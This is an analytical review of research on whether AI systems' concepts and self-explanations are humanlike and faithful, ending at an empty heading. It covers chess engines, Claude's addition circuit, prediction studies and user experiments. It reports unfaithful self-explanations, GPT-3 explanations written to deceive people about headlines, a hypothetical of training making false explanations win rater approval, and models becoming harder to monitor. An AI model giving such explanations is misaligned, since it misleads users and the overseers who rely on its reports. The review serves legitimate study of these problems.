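Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). The test directly measured simulatability, because the players had to predict AlphaZero's choices in positions they hadn't seen. But nearly half of the improvement came from one player, who had started with no correct answers.

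Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average matches the players' scores, but the standard error looks too small. Each change is a whole number of positions, and no set of changes that fits these results gives a standard error below about 0.32. With that minimum standard error, the p-value would be about 0.02. Counting only the eight rises and two falls, regardless of their size, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

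The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked for stranger moves the second time. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less prone to it, since they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. In their earlier test with programs, some of the student programs trained on random positions as a control. A similar group of grandmasters studying AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the tested concepts would have shown how much those concepts mattered. Such a group would be hard to recruit, and the researchers present the study as a proof of concept.

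### A bishop that goes too far on purpose

In one of the positions, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that brings the bishop into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it further, to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This is the position the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

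The free move harms Black. Black castles, which puts the king behind the advanced pawn, and a few moves later White trades the queen for a knight and a bishop, giving up nine points for six by the usual count. White still has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn had stayed on h7.

Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but it is unusual to combine them so that a small detour makes a long-term sacrifice work. In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from none of four correct to two of four, and described the pawn idea as "not natural". Other comments on the positions included "something new" and "very complicated".

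Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They tried to interpret the concept by measuring its links to concepts that people had already named, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. That helps a little, but it doesn't give a rule for finding the bishop move. The player may have learned to recognise a kind of position without being able to say why AlphaZero plays as it does.

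### Maia and engines that play like people

Another approach is to build a program that plays as people do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that strong programs approach problems so differently from people that they can be hard to learn from. They trained a network called Maia to predict the moves people would make in online games, with nine versions that each cover players within a narrow range of ratings.

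Weakening a strong engine doesn't have the same effect. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how far ahead Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, could search. The strongest versions still best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) combined the separate versions of Maia into one network that takes both players' ratings into account. It predicted 53.3% of people's moves, averaged over three skill levels, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia, 44.5% for the best version of Leela (an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero) and 40.4% for the best version of Stockfish.

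Maia-2 also models how people improve more believably than the original Maia, which might predict the right move at one rating, a blunder at the next and the right move again at the one after. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of sampled positions for the original Maia, compared with 27% for Maia-2. A tutor could use such predictions to choose which mistakes to work on, starting with those that slightly stronger players have stopped making. This may be a more realistic goal for a student than copying Stockfish.

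Both papers propose such models as a basis for teaching, but neither shows that people learn more from them. Tang and colleagues tested Maia-2 with people by measuring how often players wanted a rematch. No published trial seems to have assigned learners to a humanlike engine or a strong one and compared their progress. Maia's internal representation may also be less humanlike than its moves.

The closest evidence suggests that people can learn a lot from engines that don't play like them. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied early chess computers, which reached different players at different times. The computers helped players improve by substituting for scarce human training partners. But they didn't make typical human mistakes, so players didn't learn from them how to exploit such mistakes. A humanlike engine might teach that skill, even if a stronger engine is better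 at showing which move is best.

Professional Go players have also learned from AI. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, in which players' decisions improved when they used ideas suggested by an AI program. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who helped create the Go program AlphaGo, recalls that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human patterns for playing in the corners, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study the new patterns.

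Understanding an unfamiliar strategy doesn't always make people willing to use it. Dharna and colleagues also quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy who often played against the program Diplodocus. Zijlstra adopted its habit of moving into safe regions when under attack, but not its full opening for Germany, which relies heavily on one alliance. Zijlstra suspects that the opening would improve experienced players' average results, but finds it too risky and would hate to throw away a good game. A program more like Zijlstra might give advice that is easier to accept but worse on average.

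### Human concepts in early and late layers

Even within one network, some layers may be more humanlike than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They took positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight on a strong outpost, and tested how accurately simple classifiers could detect each concept from a layer's activations. One of the classifiers was adapted from the AlphaZero study.

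The better methods reached about 70% to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but this had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50% if half of the positions contained the concept, so some concepts had become almost impossible to detect.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that playing well makes a network's representations less like human thinking. This goes further than their evidence, because they compared layers of one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. The late layers have to produce a move, so the network may use a concept early on and then discard it once it is no longer needed. The classifiers could also miss a concept that a late layer represents in a more complicated way.

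The early match also weakens in unfamiliar positions. Lomasov and colleagues tested the classifiers on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Classifiers trained on standard chess became less accurate for every concept. For knight outposts, the most accurate method fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper describes the overall drop as 10% to 20%, but its table shows falls of between 1 and 12 percentage points. The network's apparent human concepts seem to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces.

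These results are a reason not to call a whole network humanlike because one layer matches people. If the pattern holds more widely, it also makes explanation harder. Schut and colleagues chose late layers in AlphaZero because those tend to hold more complex concepts and affect the move more directly. An explanation based on early layers might use familiar terms but leave out much of what decides the move. However, AlphaZero is a different kind of network from the transformer, and no one asked people to learn from the transformer's early and late layers.

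### New words for machine concepts

One response is to change the network, as AligNet does by training vision models to match human similarity judgments. Hewitt and colleagues propose expanding human language instead. They want people and machines to share new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Chess players already have words like "fork" and "pin", which let them discuss a position without describing every piece. Hewitt and colleagues think a useful word for an AlphaZero concept would similarly need to be precise enough to be informative and general enough to use often.

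They demonstrate a simple version with language models. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of preferred responses. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. One word controls the length of a response and another makes responses more varied. A third stands for responses the model itself rates as good, so people can use it to see what those responses are like. The first two are good evidence that new words can help people control a model, but it is harder to show that a word helps people understand one.

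Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though existing words can explain a new idea at length, because long descriptions slow communication and are hard to combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people already understand. But a name doesn't explain an unfamiliar concept, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They also say that a new word works only if the learner can grasp the concept, so new words wouldn't help with concepts that people can't learn at all.

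The grandmasters' results are consistent with both views. The grandmasters seem to have learned something without any new words, so a shared vocabulary isn't always necessary. But even the researchers struggled to say what the two positions had in common, which makes the concept hard to discuss or correct. Teaching the same concepts to two groups, but giving only one group names for them, would show whether names help.

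Hewitt and colleagues disagree with those who expect the problem to disappear as larger models become more like people. They argue that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen as machines become superhuman. They also point to small changes in a prompt that make no sense to people but completely change a model's response. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate vision networks have become worse matches for monkeys' brains, which is also evidence against the idea that models automatically become more like people as they improve, at least in vision.

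Another objection is that new words can be vague and hide details, so researchers should aim for a complete map of a network's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map would produce understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still can't fully explain its behaviour from the map. But a complete map could help people check whether a new word refers to one thing in the network or to several. Without some check like this, people could agree on a word for an AlphaZero concept and still be wrong about when the program uses it.

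## Language models that explain themselves in human terms

AlphaZero only outputs moves, but people can ask a language model how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, then wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Many people would give the same explanation, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside Haiku. Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations tend to sound human whatever happens inside the model.

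### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation using a more readable copy of the model, in which features like those of a sparse autoencoder replace many of the original units. They mapped how these features influenced one another as the model produced its answer, and found two groups of features that processed the sum in parallel.

One group of features estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. The labels are rough, so 59 can count as near 57. The other group worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 fed into a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which fed into a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two groups supported 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

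The model's explanation was partly right, because the model combined the 6 and the 9 in one step, much as people remember that they make 15. But the traced calculation didn't carry a 1 or add the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, so the model hadn't switched to the school method there.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active where the addition was less obvious, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could work out the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps do the addition rather than just being active during it.

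Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating people's written explanations. Those didn't show it how to add within its own layers, so it developed its own method during training. The model would therefore probably have given the same explanation whichever method it used. This differs from deliberate deception, which would require the model to represent its real method and hide it.

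Other language models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by a method like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, for example, moving 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, which gives the last digit of the sum without carrying. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circular representations of numbers that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition in general.

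Still, the Claude example is only one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also describes a case where Claude's written reasoning did match its computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of a calculation. The second finding is less certain, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

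### Predicting a model's answers to related questions

The best evidence that self-explanations are informative comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

The researchers turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. One dataset contained dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. A model answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second question from the same dataset, usually a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. An observer saw the first question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second question, once without the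 explanation and once with it.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used 7,000 pairs of questions. The observers were five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and no people took part.

Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

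If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy only with explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations add. Some of its questions also depended on knowledge the explanations didn't provide. In one case, a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the observer had to predict whether the model would also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

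Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The gain averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

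One of these explanations concerned a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Swerving is an active measure, so the stated principle can't account for both answers, and an observer who believed it would predict the second one wrongly. Hidden bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations, though. On questions about income, explanations were misleading more often when education or occupation changed than when sex or race did.

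Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was always slightly more useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. They see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But across the five families, other models' explanations produced about 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. So most of an explanation's usefulness here doesn't depend on access to the internals of the model it describes.

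### How a wrong explanation can predict well

These results are compatible with the addition example, because an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing its mechanism. Suppose someone believes that Claude carries the 1 and uses that belief to predict its answers to other sums. The table compares the school method with a simplified version of the method that Lindsey and colleagues found, in which the model makes a rough estimate and picks the closest number with the right last digit. The faults in the last two rows are invented.

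| Sum | Carrying the 1 | Rough estimate plus last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 |
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 85 |
| 32 + 44, with a rough estimate of 82 | 76 | 86 |
| 36 + 59, with the last-digit step changed to 3 + 1 | 84 | 94 |

When everything works, both methods give the same answers, so the wrong explanation predicts them perfectly. But an error can make the answers differ. If the rough estimate for 32 + 44 were 82, the model would answer 86, because 86 is closer to 82 than 76 is. Someone who believed the school explanation would have no reason to expect this mistake, since the sum doesn't involve a carry.

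In the last row, researchers change the model's last-digit step to add 3 and 1 instead of 6 and 9. The school method would then have nothing to carry, so it would give 84. The model would still have its rough estimate of 92, so it would give 94. The wrong explanation is usually good enough for a user who only wants to predict the model's answer, but not for a developer who wants to repair or modify the model.

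The explanation about carrying would also earn no credit in the test by Mayne and colleagues, because an observer who can add already expects 95. To be useful there, an explanation has to reveal something the observer wouldn't have assumed, such as how much the patient's age matters to the model. The observer can then expect a different answer for an older patient, even without knowing how the model's layers combine age with everything else.

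Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is stricter and requires the explanation to correctly describe what produced the output. Both standards are reasonable, but meeting the looser one is weak evidence of meeting the stricter one. It is also weak evidence that the explanation would help an observer predict the model's behavior in unfamiliar cases, because most of Mayne and colleagues' follow-up questions differed from the originals in only one or two features.

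### People gain less than language models do

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a changed version of the question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. Participants made their predictions without GPT-4's explanation in one phase and with it in the next.

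Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question, but could mislead when they included a convincing detail that didn't apply. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers.

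Language models gained much more in the same study. The explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average and a weaker one's by about 30. Part of the difference may be because the models could apparently decline to guess, while people had to choose. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, even though there were only two possible answers. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found with five language models may therefore not apply to people. However, the study tested 28 people on explanations from an older model, so it can't rule out that people would benefit too.

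Language models may also be unusual observers because they resemble the models they are predicting. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. Half of the classifiers' answers were wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifiers' answers, observers scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes on those datasets.

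Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In a task about people's professions, one method's explanation linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another's only identified academic words such as "professor" as evidence against it. Observers scored the same on average with either method. The result of Mayne and colleagues still holds, because they subtracted the accuracy observers reached without explanations. But this shows that a high score alone is weak evidence of a good explanation, and that a person might start from a very different baseline.

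The kind of explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small open models answer questions about a passage of text and explain their answers. GPT-5 mini then used the explanations to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved its accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved it by 18 to 24. More fluent wording didn't help much. When a language model rewrote a list of the most influential parts of the passage as a smooth sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

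Even the step-by-step reasoning was useful partly because it contained information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so explanations based on their text may leave out more of how they reached an answer.

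### Humanlike concepts of objects

An explanation might be more useful if its words have the same meaning for the model and the reader. For example, if a model's concept of a tool covers the same objects as a person's, the person can apply an explanation about tools to new cases. Several recent studies suggest that language models organise everyday objects much as people do.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million triplet judgments of the 1,854 objects in THINGS from language models, some of which also handle images. The researchers could explain these judgments with 66 dimensions, which they found interpretable and similar, but not identical, to those behind human judgments. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions for people, such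 as "food-related", "animal-related" and "metallic or artificial".

Models seem able to learn much of this structure from text alone. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. They used its internal representations of the descriptions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. People had judged photographs, while the model had only text. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, 43.5% for an older method that gives each word a fixed representation, and a ceiling of about 67%.

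Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Models with extra training to follow instructions matched human judgments better, while the number of parameters made little difference. However, this study and the one by Du and colleagues relied on the models' answers, not their activations. A model's answers could look humanlike because it has learned what people say about objects, just as Claude learned what people say about addition.

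*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) gives another reason for caution. It found that GPT-3's triplet judgments matched people's fairly well, but its direct similarity ratings for pairs of things matched much less well. People's concepts seemed more stable across tasks than GPT-3's.

Newer models still have a related problem with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated words on qualities such as emotion and sensation, and also described words freely. On the 93 words in both tests, the models reached 78.4% of the highest achievable agreement with people when rating, but only 31.8% when describing. Explanations are more like free descriptions than ratings, so a good score on ratings or triplets may overstate how humanlike a model's explanations are.

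Concepts that depend on the senses and movement may also be a weak point. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found that models trained only on text didn't recover the sensory and motor parts of human concepts. Some of the object studies also report matches with brain activity, but Jia's controls are a reason to be wary of those matches.

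### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model's explanations help people predict its behavior better when its concepts are more humanlike. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) came close to part of this question, using eight models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took explanations people had written of why a model got an example wrong, and checked whether the words mentioned in them were the ones that most influenced each model. BERT-base matched people's explanations best, although several other models were more accurate. No one in the study used the explanations to predict the models' answers.

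A direct test could start with the models that Studdiford and colleagues have already scored. People would predict several models' answers, with and without seeing the models' explanations, on questions where some of the models differ from human judgment. The models should be about equally accurate, since people could otherwise do well just by expecting the right answer.

The models should also have had similar training after they learned to predict text. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction training makes models' similarity judgments more humanlike. An analysis by Mayne and colleagues of one model at different stages suggests this later training may also make explanations more useful for prediction. If the test mixed models with and without this training, the humanlike ones could have better explanations even if their concepts made no difference.

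Researchers would also have to report how accurately people predict each model both with and without explanations. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy from 80% to 84% for a humanlike model and from 60% to 70% for a less humanlike one. The less humanlike model's explanations help more, because they reduce people's errors by 25% rather than 20%, but people still predict the humanlike model better.

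## When an explanation convinces without informing

Testing what people can predict takes a careful experiment, so researchers often ask whether an explanation seems convincing or trustworthy instead. The answers can be very misleading. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, and persuasive examples can convince people whether or not a network is right. As Herman warned, people tend to trust models that match their expectations, so experimenters have to vary how well an explanation fits those expectations separately from how faithful it is.

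### Doctors, students and a faithfulness score

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) studied 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to decide which image classifiers to recommend. For each classifier, they saw an image, a saliency map and an "F-score" between 0 and 1 measuring how faithful the map was. The F-score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which a simple model built from the explanation gives about the same output as the classifier.

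Han and colleagues invented the classifiers and drew the maps themselves. Each map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and had either a very high score, such as 0.95, or a very low one, such as 0.05. Participants saw all four combinations in each of three tasks. They were told that every classifier was 97% accurate, and could rate each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

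Doctors were the experts at telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Students were the experts at telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers taught them, but not the doctors, what to look for. The table shows how much a well-placed map or a high F-score raised the average rating.

| Group and task | Well-placed map, high F-score | Well-placed map, low F-score | High F-score, well-placed map | High F-score, misplaced map |
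|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (experts), X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students (laypeople), X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students (taught), butterflies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors (untaught), butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The second column of numbers is the best evidence of persuasion. When a map's F-score is high, experts should care which part of the image it highlights, because a faithful map that highlights the wrong part is a good reason to distrust the classifier. When the score is very low, the map reveals almost nothing about the classifier, so the highlighted location shouldn't matter. But the location still had 61% of its effect on doctors looking at X-rays (1.11 out of 1.81) and 70% on the taught students. In the third task, the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and 76% of the effect remained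 in one group and 90% in the other.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on how well an explanation fits their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the first half is good, since every effect of a well-placed map on experts was significant. The evidence for the second half is weak. Only one of the four effects of faithfulness on laypeople was significant, and neither of the two on X-rays was. With well-placed maps, a high F-score even raised the doctors' ratings of X-ray classifiers more than the students' (0.82 against 0.32), although the doctors' result narrowly missed significance. (The paper gives its threshold as 0.0001, but dividing 0.05 by its 36 tests gives about 0.0014, which fits the results it counts as significant.)

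It also isn't clear that laypeople should trust a classifier more because its explanation is faithful. The F-score measures how faithful the map is, not how good the classifier is. The one significant effect came from the untaught doctors, who rated butterfly classifiers 0.80 higher when a misplaced map had a high score. They gave more support to classifiers that, according to the score, did rely on the wrong part of the butterfly. To use the map well, they would have needed to understand both butterflies and the score.

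### Maps that made no difference

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found much weaker effects when 1,058 people guessed the ages of strangers from photographs. Most participants also saw a network's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. The guesses shown all came from the same network, so only the maps differed in quality. Accurate maps came from that network and mostly highlighted the eyes, facial lines and mouth. Faulty maps came from a second network that had learned to use background brightness, and random maps highlighted areas near the edge of the picture.

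| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and accurate map | 8.0 |
| Guess and faulty map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from an AI called "Pat" | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess helped, but none of the maps significantly changed people's accuracy. Giving the network a name and a picture, which revealed nothing about how it worked, did as well as the accurate maps.

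Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. The maps made no significant difference to this either, even on photographs where the network was badly wrong. Participants rated the maps on how reasonable and easy to understand they were, giving accurate maps 5.37 out of 7, faulty ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the network seemed bad at finding faces but went along with its guesses because the ages sounded about right.

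The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in accuracy, but it can't rule out smaller effects. Random maps could also still have moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the network's. Even so, the result seems typical. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

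### When an explanation contradicts the decision-maker

An explanation that people disagree with can also make their decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judged whether newly unemployed people were likely to stay out of work for a year or more. A model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or change that rating. The 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating, while the 77 at three others saw only the rating.

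The researchers used the centres without explanations to find where the model and the counsellors disagreed. The model tended to assign a higher risk to people with a college education, but counsellors tended to lower the risk for them. They apparently believed that a degree protects against long-term unemployment.

Wan and colleagues then analysed 5,728 cases in which the model had predicted a high risk. Showing explanations was associated with a 3.5-percentage-point fall in the accuracy of final assessments in ordinary cases, and a further 10.4-point fall when college education was among the features. Most of the further fall came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. In the college cases, assessments that overrode the model were about 16 points less accurate than those that kept its assessment when counsellors had no explanation, and about 28 points less accurate when they had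 one.

Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the disputed feature and away from everything else about the person. The counsellors' beliefs could have improved the decisions if the counsellors had known something the model didn't, and the researchers accept that this might happen elsewhere. The experiment covered only six job centres, so differences between them could also explain part of the result. But it is a useful warning that even an accurate explanation of a model that doesn't think like its users may lead those users to reject good advice.

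### Why the results differ

These experiments gave people different reasons to care about the explanation. In the study by Han and colleagues, every classifier had the same accuracy, so participants had almost nothing but the map and its F-score to help them choose between classifiers. They also saw good and bad maps one after another, which made the contrast obvious. In the age experiment, each participant saw only one kind of map. Participants could judge from the face whether the network's guess seemed reasonable, so they had little need for the map.

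The form of the explanation probably matters too. A saliency map doesn't show whether a wrinkle made the network's guess higher or lower, so it is hard to disagree with. The counsellors saw a named feature raising the predicted risk when they thought it should lower it.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Han and colleagues asked whether people would recommend a classifier, and recommendations can change a lot without people's decisions getting better or worse. The other two experiments scored people's answers for correctness. The results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that fitting people's expectations has a large effect on what they say about a model and a less predictable effect on what they do with it.

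### Deceptive explanations written by a language model

Explanations in words can strongly affect what people believe. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. For one group, the feedback was only a label, "true" or "false". The other group also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning that it supported the wrong label. (A preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who judged trivia instead of headlines.)

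Wrong labels were more convincing when a deceptive explanation came with them. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and explanations raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points and explanations lowered it by a further 0.72. The last two figures may be interaction terms from the regression, in which case the actual falls would be about 1.0 and 0.4.

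Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The limits of the rating scale could produce this difference even if lies are no more persuasive. If people's initial ratings tend to be correct, deceptive explanations have more room to move them. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

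The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its reasons, when true, guaranteed that its label was right. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones, which is about as much as explanations had raised it on average. For true headlines, the difference was not significant, so people may find it harder to notice bad reasons for doubting something than bad reasons for believing it.

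People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation, though they may have overestimated their knowledge. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind weren't significantly less likely to be misled.

Even researchers can find it hard to check such explanations. One example from the trivia questions marks "the black box in a plane is black" as true, and marks as deceptive the explanation that the box is painted bright orange so people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders really are orange, so the example is wrong. The mistake may affect only that example, and the main results don't depend on it.

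### Selecting explanations that people approve of

Misleading explanations can spread without anyone intending to deceive. Developers can generate many explanations, ask people which ones they like, and keep those or train a model to produce more of them. If the raters can't check what happened inside the model, they can only judge whether an explanation is plausible.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate explanations, 60 of them faithful, and raters approve the plausible ones. The number of faithful explanations they approve depends on how many of the 60 are plausible, which depends on how humanlike the model's reasons are.

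| | Humanlike reasons | Unfamiliar reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | 50 | 15 |
| Faithful but implausible | 10 | 45 |
| Unfaithful but plausible | 20 | 20 |
| Unfaithful and implausible | 20 | 20 |
| Share faithful before selection | 60% | 60% |
| Share faithful after selection | 71% | 43% |

Human approval is a useful filter for the model with humanlike reasons. Raters approve 70 of its explanations, of which 50 are faithful. They approve 35 of the other model's explanations, of which only 15 are faithful, because they reject most of the true ones for sounding strange. The raters would be equally happy with both sets of approved explanations.

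Training could make this worse, because a false explanation can take whatever form people like best. If the second model learned to make 35 of its 40 unfaithful explanations plausible, the faithful share of the approved ones would fall to 15 out of 50, or 30%. In the original example, if checking let raters spot half of the 20 unfaithful explanations they had approved, the faithful share would return from 43% to 60%. Developers therefore need a way to test explanations against the model before using human approval to choose between them, especially if they don't know how humanlike the model is.

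### The PASTA score

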